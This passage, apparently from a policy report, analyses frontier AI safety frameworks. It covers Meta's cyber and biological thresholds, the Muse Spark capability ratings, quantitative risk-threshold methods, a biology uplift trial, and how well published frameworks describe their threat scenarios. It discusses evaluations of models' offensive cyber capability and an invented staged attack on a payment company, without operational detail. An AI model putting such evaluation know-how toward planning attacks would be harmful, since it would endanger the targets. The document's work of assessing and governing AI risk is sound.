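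Many of the world's computer systems are less well protected than that. A model that could break into hospitals running old software might do enormous damage and still fall outside the first scenario. So might a model that did nine tenths of the work and left the rest to a human accomplice.

Version 2 largely resolves this objection. The target now needs only the security typical of its kind, and a model can contribute without automating everything. For software flaws, Meta no longer requires that the model find them before defenders do or that the software use every protection. The flaws must still be ones that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. The fraud scenario now covers scams that automation significantly scales up, whereas the old one required a model to run the scam from start to finish.

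The two Muse Spark ratings suggest roughly how high the new threshold is. In April 2026, the first Muse Spark did well enough on capture-the-flag challenges to need the harder tests, but completed none of ten full attack scenarios. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found that the model handled individual techniques well but did not consistently combine them into longer operations. Meta rated it moderate. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 gained an initial foothold in six of the ten scenarios and moved further into the network in four. It also completed one attack, in one run out of 200. Meta decided that it could not rule out a high rating before safeguards, noting that outside developers could connect this model to their own tools. The threshold therefore seems reachable, since a model that rarely completes an attack can still trigger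 it.

The size of the harm remains uncertain. The cyber outcomes in version 1.1 set a high bar for the attack but required no particular loss, apart from "widespread economic damage" in the case of fraud. Version 2 sets a lower bar for the attack but requires large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, without defining either. If "significant" means tens of billions of dollars, the threshold could again be high, this time because of the size of the loss.

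### Telling high from critical

A commenter under the same LessWrong post welcomed the framework but asked whether its two upper levels were really different. Under the net-new criterion, an outcome counts as new if nobody can currently achieve it at that scale, with those actors *or for that cost*. Biological attacks are already possible, as the anthrax attacks showed, but a model that made one cheaper would be the only thing enabling an attack on a budget that was previously too small. By the commenter's reasoning, any significant uplift towards an attack that is already possible would also be unique enablement, so the high level would be empty.

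One reply is that Meta fixes the actor, scale and cost when it writes a scenario, so a saving matters only if it takes someone past that fixed point. This reply works fairly well for the chemical and biological scenarios. A model could make a cell of novices more likely to succeed at complex laboratory work even though they would still usually fail, and that model would be rated high rather than critical. The reply works badly for the cyber scenarios in version 1.1, which set the cost at "significantly less" than black-market services without giving an amount. The commenter was right about those scenarios, at least as far as the capability test goes. The high and critical levels still differed, because a critical model also had to pose a risk that Meta could not mitigate in the planned deployment.

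The post itself pointed out that the extra condition would let Meta avoid ever having to stop development, either by narrowing the planned deployment or by adding safeguards so aggressive that they made the model much less useful. The second route to critical in version 2 keeps both the condition and the phrase "uniquely enable", so it has the same problem. The difference between a "material factor" and an "essential controlling factor" is also one of degree, and Meta does not say where one becomes the other.

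The first route is an improvement because it separates the levels by when the harm could happen. The high level covers what people could do with a model after Meta deploys it, and the critical level covers what could happen while Meta is still building it. For chemical and biological harm, Meta specifies that the risks during development include theft of the model weights, use inside the company and the model acting on its own.

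Read literally, however, Meta's framework leaves no difference between the two levels once theft is considered. A thief would get all of a high-risk model's abilities, and Meta assigns levels before counting any safeguards, including security. A model that could substantially contribute to a biological attack after release could therefore also do so after a theft, which would make it critical. Meta nevertheless rated Muse Spark high. It could defend this rating for the first chemical and biological outcome, because a small cell of novices is unlikely to steal a model from a large technology company. But the second outcome concerns well-resourced groups of highly skilled people, who are much more plausible thieves.

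## Putting probabilities on a scenario

Meta's risk levels depend on whether a model could contribute substantially to a scenario, and they include no figure for how likely the scenario is. Some researchers think developers should estimate how often a scenario would happen and how much damage it would do, with and without the model, and then compare the increase with a limit chosen beforehand.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls a limit on the probability of a given harm a risk threshold. For example, a threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries have used limits like this for decades. Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent safe flight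 and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

### From a tolerance to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers keep capability thresholds but use risk estimates to set them. A company would first decide how much risk it would accept, then build risk models of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk would exceed its limit. It would still make everyday decisions by testing for the ability, as most developers do now.

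Setting a limit on expected harm first has two advantages over choosing the capability threshold directly. A company that sets its biological and cyber thresholds separately may accept far more risk in one area than in the other without noticing. Measuring both risks in expected deaths or dollars lets the company compare them. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, once a valuable model is ready, that whatever risk the model poses must be acceptable.

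A limit has to specify a time period, the type of increase it measures, and the scenarios it covers. A period of 12 months would suit a company's planning, but a group might take several years to develop a biological weapon, and its attack would then fall outside the estimate. The increase has to be absolute, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The limit can also be higher if it covers more scenarios. American rocket-launch rules once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, and later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

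*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to safeguards. Most of the researchers behind it work at SaferAI, a research organisation that wants AI companies to manage risk as the nuclear power and aviation industries do. They translate a risk tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for how capable the model is and one for how well the safeguards must work at that level of capability. The tolerance and the capability together determine how strong the safeguards must be. If the developer cannot make them that strong, it has to stop development until it can.

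In their invented example, if a model solves 60% of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench, the developer must protect the model to a specified security level to keep the chance of damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% a year. Where nobody can quantify the harm, they would accept a probability for a described event, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

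The difficult part is linking the 60% to the 1%. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by ten percentage points. They concede in a footnote that such links remain hard to establish with current methods.

### A billion-dollar outage

In its simplest form, the estimate multiplies three quantities:

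**expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success**

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to each route by which a model could help an attacker. It calculates the harm with and without AI for each route, then adds up the differences.

In an invented example, attackers make 20 attempts a year at a cyberattack that would cause an outage costing $1 billion. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds without the model, and five in 1,000 succeed with its help.

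| Attempts per year | Chance of success per attempt | Expected loss per year | Chance of at least one outage in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | $20 million | about 2% |
| 20 | 0.5% | $100 million | about 9.5% |
| 200 | 0.1% | $200 million | about 18% |
| 200 | 0.5% | $1 billion | about 63% |

The last column comes from the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of success and *n* the number of attempts. It assumes that the attempts are independent, which would be wrong if every attacker relied on the same software flaw and defenders repaired it after the first attack. The expected loss is an average over many years. With 20 attempts and the model's help, it is about $100 million a year, but most years would cost nothing and roughly one in ten would cost a billion dollars or more.

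A developer can also start from the yearly risk it will tolerate and work back to a capability threshold. If it tolerated at most a 5% yearly chance of the outage, with 20 attempts a year, each attempt's chance of success would have to stay below about 0.26%. Experts would have to judge what a model that raised the chance to 0.26% could do in tests, for instance how much of a simulated attack it would finish unaided, and that performance would be the capability threshold. A stronger model that raised the chance to 0.5% would need safeguards that denied attackers its help in about 61% of attempts. With 200 attempts a year, a 5% limit would be impossible to meet, because the risk without any AI is already 18%. The developer would have to state its tolerance as an increase over that figure.

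If an attack has several stages that must all succeed, its chance of success is itself the product of the chances for each stage. Three stages with a 10% chance each give the 0.1% in the example. A model could raise this to 0.5% by lifting one stage from 10% to 50%, or by lifting all three from 10% to about 17%. A developer that tested each stage separately and found modest help everywhere might therefore miss a fivefold increase in the overall chance of success. The developer could also overestimate the risk if a test showed that a model made one stage certain to succeed, since 99% of attacks would still fail.

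Google's cyber threshold refers to expected harm, so it requires some estimate of this kind, whereas OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity does not. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore reach High while remaining below Google's threshold.

### How SaferAI filled in the numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models for SaferAI in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The scenarios range from amateur phishing, through ransomware and infrastructure sabotage, to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers use four factors instead of three because they split attempts per year into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. They also break the chance of success down into the steps of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics.

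For the baseline, the researchers combined figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and news reports, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. A specialist reviewed each model. The researchers then had to estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability, measured by the hardest task it could complete on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts had already turned Cybench results into probabilities.

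No data connect a benchmark score to the number of criminals who will attack, so the team asked cybersecurity experts for estimates. It approached 43, and nine agreed to take part. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their reasons in a workshop and then revised their estimates. The experts covered one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which required about 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five imaginary specialists. The team then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges by computer to produce a distribution of yearly losses for each scenario.

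The best AI systems of October 2025 raised estimated losses above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. Estimated losses were significantly higher still for a system able to complete all the tasks in both benchmarks. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others from AI making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

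Estimated losses fell in the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated specialists expected the AI tools of the time to slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, and cutting off the high end of a range skewed toward large losses lowers its average. At least part of the fall therefore comes from the method, so it doesn't show that AI makes spies less dangerous.

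Both the human experts and the simulated ones assessed the ransomware scenario for small companies. Their probabilities differed by only about 6% on average, but the simulated experts gave figures up to 70% lower for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the size of the damage. These gaps multiply, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. Eight of the nine models rely on simulated experts, so their totals may be too low.

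*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes four checks on the simulated experts:

- whether they could tell hard tasks from easy ones
- whether their estimates of uplift rose with the difficulty of the task
- whether they responded sensibly to stronger attackers and better defences
- whether the trends in their answers resembled those of human groups

Of the four checks, only the one on task difficulty uses a measurement, the time the fastest human team took to solve each exercise. None compares an estimate with what attackers later did. Some of the human experts' answers were also questionable. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

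Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and think comparisons between scenarios are more useful. Their models assume that attackers can use the AI system without restrictions and that defenders do not improve. The assumption about attackers matches the way developers write harm scenarios, but the one about defenders is more pessimistic than Karnofsky's standard, which allows for defenders to respond.

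The estimates for stronger systems are also now more relevant than those for 2025 systems. The highest Cybench score the team used was 55%, far below Muse Spark 1.1's score on a public set of hacking challenges in July 2026.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also covers phishing. Like SaferAI, it uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. An analyst who learns something new about one event can then update the probabilities of the others.

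### What data exist for each term

The number of attempts is the hardest term to observe. Criminals publicise some successes but almost no failures, and companies often conceal attacks to protect their reputation. For an attack that nobody has yet tried, the baseline is zero, so estimating that AI will double or triple the number of attempts still gives zero. Someone has to propose an absolute number instead. Koessler and colleagues observe that the relevant knowledge is also split between governments, which have intelligence on malicious groups, and companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them.

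In the outage example, this gap affects the yearly chance of an outage more than the model does. With 20 attempts, the model raises that chance from 2% to 9.5%. If there are really 200 attempts, the chance is 18% even without the model.

Researchers can at least run experiments to help estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. Anterola and colleagues rely on a simulated corporate network in which an attack takes 32 steps. They consider it the best public evidence on whether AI can carry out long attacks, but not a measure of how often real attacks succeed. The exercise fixes how the attacker enters the network to make results comparable, so it doesn't show how often a real attacker would get in.

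There are many estimates of harm per year, but they differ. Anterola and colleagues use a figure of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totalled $16.6 billion, about one thirtieth of that. Much of the gap exists because many victims never report the crime and the larger figure includes what organisations spend on defence.

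The bigger problem is that both totals consist largely of ordinary crime. The FBI received 859,532 complaints, with an average reported loss of about $19,000. A billion-dollar outage would cost about 50,000 times as much, and records of common losses are a poor guide to rare ones of that size. Yet rare catastrophes may account for much of the expected harm, and Murray and colleagues found no good way for experts to estimate them by intuition. They suggest modelling extreme losses separately in future.

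Anterola and colleagues say that their success rates, numbers of attacks and adjustments for different ways of releasing a model are their own assumptions, offered as illustrations. They concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too limited to support any number, and listed what was missing.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on one part of the biological scenario comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked alone, without instruction, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its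 genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked AI tools on their devices. The models ran without the classifiers that normally filter out dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

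The trial's main measure, chosen before it began, was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.759).

The rest of the results, though, slightly favor the group with AI. It had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without it. The group with AI also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

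Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have reduced success by about a quarter. They estimated the probability of at least some benefit at about 85%. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

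Participants' conversations with the AI systems may explain why the help was limited. The systems gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice may not recognise. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

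Far fewer participants succeeded than the team had planned for, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The main result therefore doesn't prove that AI makes no difference.

The trial tests one stage of the formula's chance of success, which is whether novices can do the laboratory work once they have a laboratory. The organisers supplied the equipment and a stock of materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish. The trial did not measure how many groups would try to make a weapon, whether they could buy what they needed without attracting attention, whether they could release the result or how many people would die. If everything else stayed the same, an uplift of 1.4 at this stage would multiply the expected harm by 1.4, and the upper end of the interval would multiply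 it by 2.6. How much harm this adds depends on the harm expected without AI, for which there is no good figure.

The result is also specific to the users studied and the summer of the study. Trained biologists can judge a model's answers and ask better questions, so they may gain more from using it. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their estimate as the worst that frontier models could do, because later systems make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences and people are getting better at using these systems.

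The trial does not refute OpenAI's judgement that its deep research tool came close to giving novices meaningful help. It could easily have failed to detect a doubling of the odds, and OpenAI had not stated how much help it would count as meaningful.

### Are the numbers only guesses?

An obvious objection to these estimates is that most of the numbers are guesses, and multiplying guesses compounds the errors. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives an example that uses rough powers of ten. It multiplies the roughly three million queries that a medium-sized AI platform receives in a year by four other factors to get an expected liability of about $10,000. If three of those factors were each ten times too low, the expected liability would be about $10 million. The paper presents the calculation as an illustration and does not claim to convert test scores into real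 harm.

One argument for estimating probabilities is that developers are already guessing at them. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has written that level down. A framework that refers to "significant" help for novices relies on somebody's opinion about how many people would try, how many would succeed and how much damage they would do. Outsiders cannot correct that opinion unless it is disclosed. Once the figures are written down, experts can find the exact one they disagree about, which is the main reason Murray and colleagues give for publishing theirs.

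The laboratory trial shows how results can correct a numerical forecast. Before the results came in, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so they had badly overestimated what novices could do, especially with AI. However, their predicted ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's, a little over two, was still within the trial's margin of error. If they had predicted only that AI would provide significant uplift, there would have been no figure to correct.

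A company that wants to release a model can still choose low estimates, and the result will look more scientific than a plain assertion. Koessler and colleagues propose that regulators check the estimates, companies bring in outside assessors, or different people estimate different stages of an attack so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate.

Even honest estimates may be too imprecise to settle a decision. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that estimates for rare catastrophes tend to yield a very broad range and no clear line, so thresholds need a margin of safety. Suppose experts in the outage example can say only that there will be between 20 and 200 attempts a year. With the model's help, the yearly chance of an outage is then between 9.5% and 63%. A developer that tolerated a 20% chance could not tell whether the model exceeded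 its limit. If it wanted a margin of safety, it would assume 200 attempts.

For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. An estimate above the limit might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but would not automatically block a release. They would give the estimates more weight as the methods improve. This seems sensible for cyberattacks, where estimates can be checked against police records, simulated networks and frequent real incidents. For biological weapons, developers will have to rely mainly on capability tests for now, and a trial like Hong's can show how well good test scores predict results in a real laboratory.

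## What a scenario description should contain and how much of it to publish

Experts can put a probability on a scenario only if they all have the same scenario in mind. If one expert pictures a teenager attacking a hospital and another pictures a hostile state attacking a power grid, the average of their estimates applies to neither attack. Testers face a similar problem when they choose which tasks to give a model. So how well anyone can check a threshold depends on how fully the developer describes the harm behind it.

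The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report of February 2026 goes through each part of a threat model. The Forum is the developers' industry body, so the report is a fair guide to what they consider practical. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), published by the UK AI Security Institute, summarises what companies, governments and researchers think a good framework looks like. It divides a framework into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. Scenarios belong to the first area, but a company also needs them in the other two, to choose safeguards and to explain its decisions.

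Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose seven criteria and 21 indicators that outsiders can use to grade a framework from A to F. They concede that the rubric contains no sample commitments, so it is more useful for checking a description than for writing one.

### Nine things to include

A developer could draw up the following list from these publications and a few others.

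1. The actor. The Frontier Model Forum asks developers to specify the attacker and to state assumptions about skills and resources, from novices to the most capable organised groups. It observes that cyber thresholds mostly concern novices and rarely cover expert groups, which could do the most damage. Some harms have no attacker, because they arise from the AI system's own behaviour. For those, the developer should state what the system was doing and which machines and accounts it could use.

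2. The target. Several companies define their cyber thresholds by success against well-protected systems, but the Frontier Model Forum finds little agreement on what good protection is. A developer therefore has to list the protections it assumes.

3. The steps, and the hardest one. Besides the kill chain, the same report asks developers to identify bottlenecks, the steps that most often stop attackers. A developer can then direct its safeguards at the help that would get someone past them.

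4. What the model adds. This depends on the baseline, and the Frontier Model Forum's brief on biosafety treats the choice of baseline as an open question. If the baseline moves forward every year, each new model may seem to add little to the last one, even as the total danger grows. A baseline fixed at one year avoids this but gradually loses touch with what attackers can really get. Whichever it chooses, the developer should give a date and say which tools the baseline includes.

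5. Access, tools and time. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum quoted it in May 2025, is a good example. It assumes attackers with full access to the model, funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start, and compares them with people using the online resources of 2023.

6. The size, speed and reversibility of the harm. The cyber report asks for an estimated impact. Speed and reversibility come from the Forum's general risk taxonomy and from the conditions that OpenAI and Meta set for including a risk. The size needs a figure and a unit, since "significant" can mean almost anything.

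7. Likelihood and uncertainty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises developers to map how likely an outcome is against how severe it would be, and to add qualitative assessments where numbers are weak. A range is more honest than a single figure.

8. Evidence that each step is feasible. Alaga and colleagues ask whether there is a clear causal pathway from a framework's measures to an acceptable level of risk, whether experiments or case studies support it, and whether experts find it credible. The same questions suit the pathway from a model to a harm. They rank experiments and case studies above expert opinion, because experts may share a bias.

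9. When to revise. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers should update a threat model as they learn from incidents, tests, security research and intelligence on attackers. Alaga and colleagues would also have a framework state the conditions under which it is valid, and name points at which the company must update it before going on with development or release.

Companies will find evidence the hardest item to supply, partly for a reason the biosafety brief explains. A single test result is unlikely to show clearly that a model has crossed a biological threshold, and nobody yet knows which combination of results would. The brief instead matches methods to questions. Comparing people who have access to the model with people who don't suits questions about troubleshooting, and exercises with specialists suit questions about whether a model can generate or judge ideas for a weapon.

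### Rewriting a one-line scenario

The billion-dollar outage in the earlier calculation had a cost, a number of attempts and a chance of success, but no attacker or victim. As a framework might put it, the scenario would be:

*Criminals could use the model to cause a billion-dollar outage.*

Nobody can test this sentence. A tester would not know whether to recruit beginners or professionals, or what kind of network to build for them. "Use" covers everything from polishing a ransom note to running the entire attack. Almost any event "could" happen, so no test result would count against the claim. It is also unclear whether the billion dollars is the victim's own loss or the loss to everyone who depends on the victim.

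The table below fills in the nine items. All the details are invented.

| Item | One-line version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Criminals" | Five people who have broken into smaller companies before, have $200,000 to spend and want a ransom |
| Target | None | A company that processes card payments for shops in several countries, with security staff on duty day and night and a backup system |
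| Steps | None | Enter the network (50% chance), reach the payment systems (20%), keep them shut down for three days (1%). The last is the hardest because the company can switch to its backup |
| What the model adds | "Use" | Raises the chance of the last step from 1% to 5%, compared with the public tools of January 2026, including older AI models. No help with the other two |
| Access, tools and time | None | A paid account without refusals or monitoring, ordinary software and six months |
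| Harm | "Billion-dollar outage" | $1 billion in lost sales and repair costs across all the shops and the company. Losses begin within minutes. Payments resume after three days, but most of the lost sales do not come back |
| Likelihood | "Could" | 20 attempts a year, but possibly as many as 200. With 20, the yearly chance of an outage rises from about 2% to about 9.5% |
| Evidence | None | Records of past break-ins for the first two steps, exercises on a defended copy of such a network for the third, records of past outages for the cost |
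| Revision | None | Every year, or sooner if such an attack happens, a new model does much better in the exercises, or payment companies change how they restore service |

Each step's probability applies if the group has completed the earlier steps. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 0.1% chance of success per attempt without the model and 0.5% with it, as in the earlier calculation.

Dividing the scenario into steps helps a developer decide what to test. An exercise about entering networks would reveal little, because even a model that made entry certain would only double the overall chance, to 0.2%. But a model that made both of the easier steps certain would raise the chance tenfold, to 1%, without helping with the hardest step. A developer that follows the Forum's advice and concentrates on bottlenecks should therefore also track how much a model helps with the other steps.

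The rewritten version also makes it possible to calculate how much testing would be enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 5%, at the usual level of statistical significance, the developer would need nearly 300 exercises with the model and as many without it. Each would require a team of defenders and could last three days. No company is likely to do this, so the developer would have to use an easier test, such as scoring how far attackers get in delaying the switch to the backup, and then argue that the score predicts a long shutdown. Readers of the one-line version couldn't tell what outcome the easier test was meant to predict.

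Outsiders can also challenge the rewritten version. Suppose an engineer at a payment company objects that backups nearly always take over within an hour, so the chance of a three-day shutdown without AI is 0.1%, not 1%. That would lower the overall chance without the model to 0.01%. The engineer could not have made that objection to the original sentence.

A scenario this detailed describes only one of thousands of possible attacks, so a developer might focus on payment companies and overlook airlines. The Frontier Model Forum lists realistic and comprehensive scenarios as the difficult part of basing thresholds on outcomes. Developers can partly address this by stating which details could change without affecting the conclusion. Here, the payment company could stand for any business that has a backup of similar quality and whose three-day closure would cost others about $1 billion. The size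 of the group probably matters little, but the backup matters a great deal, so a target without one would need a separate scenario.

### How published frameworks fare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, is the most detailed outside rating of these documents. It scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from SaferAI's own risk management framework. The criteria fall under four headings, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Within each heading, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% for partial coverage with little detail, 50% for moderate coverage and 100% for exemplary coverage.

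The risk modelling criteria, which belong under risk identification, are closest to the list above. Meta scored highest on them with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%. The other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. The researchers credited Meta for publishing a concrete threat scenario for each catastrophic outcome. They also credited xAI for describing five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, and called this description the leading practice in the industry.

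Several of the nine items were missing nearly everywhere:

- No company published the probability and severity of its scenarios. Cohere rated types of harm from low to very high, and NVIDIA had a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but neither company applied its ratings to particular scenarios.
- No company committed itself to using the findings of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to improve its risk models.
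- Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less for watching changes outside the model, such as more capable attackers. Without that, a company will not know when its assumptions have gone out of date.
- Only Anthropic mentioned having outsiders validate its threat modelling, and then only for the security of its models.

A company's total score reflects little of the quality of its scenarios, because most of the criteria concern other matters. Anthropic came first overall with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Meta had 21%. Cohere came last with 8%, yet scored highest for explaining how it decides which risks are most severe and probable. The scores for risk modelling are a better guide than the overall ranking to whether a threshold has a good reason behind it.

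The researchers acknowledge that these scores also have limits. They assessed whether a framework describes a practice, but could not assess how well the company carries it out. A detailed but mistaken pathway to a weapon could therefore score higher than a correct one given in outline. They read only the frameworks, so careful work that a company did not publish earned no points, while a promise that it later broke could still earn some. Distinguishing a "partial" from a "moderate" treatment required judgement, although they published their reasons for all 780 scores. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

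Some of the scores are now out of date. The researchers quote Meta's old cyber scenario about fully automated attacks on fully patched networks, so the 41% applies to the earlier framework, not the April 2026 version. They also used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company has since rewritten.

For the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts reviewed evidence up to 3 June 2026. They gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-minus, OpenAI's a C-plus, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C-minus and xAI's a D. Each grade is the average of the reviewers' marks, and the reviewers decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. They praised Meta's "strong threat modeling" but considered its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate and objected that it had not disclosed its thresholds. The panel had probably seen version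 2 of Meta's framework, because the index mentions provisions on loss of control that first appeared in that version.

Both ratings commend Meta's scenarios, but their agreement is weaker confirmation because the ratings are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers did the grading. Unlike SaferAI, these reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, including in its threat modelling. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, which may explain part of the difference.

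The panel also noted that no company had run an uplift trial with the flagship model that the index assessed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that no model report met STREAM, a standard set of reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests. The paper proposes testing models in scenarios with standard attacker profiles and resource limits, so that results from different companies are comparable. Shared profiles would fill in the items on the actor, access and tools for every company, though each company would still have to explain why it expects attackers like these.

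Missing information causes the same problem for all such ratings. The Future of Life Institute admits that companies control what they disclose, so raters struggle to tell a company that has analyzed a risk poorly from one that has analyzed it well but published little.

### Why developers withhold the steps

Some companies deliberately withhold details. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of 2025 frameworks, Meta withheld the detailed steps of its scenarios that year to balance transparency against security. Anthropic kept a list of specific CBRN capabilities that would lead it to add stronger safeguards, and shared it only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum.

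Publishing a detailed scenario could help someone plan an attack. A good description of a biological scenario identifies the step at which most groups fail and the kind of advice that would get them past it. A company also cannot recall a published document if it later discovers that a sentence helps attackers too much.

The worry applies less to cyberattacks. MITRE ATT&CK is already public, and so are the nine risk models that SaferAI's researchers built on it. Defenders can also use such information to fix weak points, sometimes within days, whereas protecting people against a new pathogen takes longer. A company that is equally secretive about cyberattack and pathogen scenarios is probably too secretive about one of them.

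Critics object that if the steps are secret, nobody outside the company can check the threshold. Alaga and colleagues say a framework should be complete enough for a third party to implement it independently, a standard comparable to replication in science. They want companies to explain why they chose each measure, because outsiders otherwise cannot judge whether it would work. They also warn of "safety washing", in which a company claims that its framework is better than it is. Basing a threshold on a secret scenario makes this easy, since the company can answer any criticism by citing analysis that the critic has not seen.

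This objection is right about the effect of secrecy, but publishing the steps would not be enough to remove that effect. xAI's framework contains the five-step description that SaferAI praised. Its numerical threshold for biological and chemical risks is that the model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. According to the Future of Life Institute, that threshold is not tied to any particular threat scenario. Outsiders can read the steps and the threshold, but without an argument connecting them, they cannot work out why one in 20 is low enough to prevent the harm.

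Most of the dispute concerns only two or three of the nine items. The steps, the bottleneck and the exact help a model gives can assist an attacker, as can the questions in a test. The size of the harm, the date of the baseline, the attacker's budget and the yearly probability are of almost no use to anyone planning a crime. Security does not explain why Meta leaves "significant financial loss" undefined, because no criminal would benefit from learning whether Meta meant $10 million or $10 billion. Nor does it explain why none of the twelve had published how likely they think their scenarios are.

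Companies also have legal reasons to be vague. SaferAI's researchers point out that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer "severe harm" to a figure, whatever its security staff think. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is being vague because of attackers or lawsuits, which is a good reason to ask companies to say which items they have withheld and why.

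### Showing the full version to a few people

A company can write a full scenario description for people it trusts to keep the details secret and a shorter one for everyone else. The law already allows something like this. The EU Code of Practice requires its signatories to supply their frameworks to the EU AI Office, whereas Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish theirs. A company subject to both could give the office the scenario's steps and the test results and leave them out of the public version.

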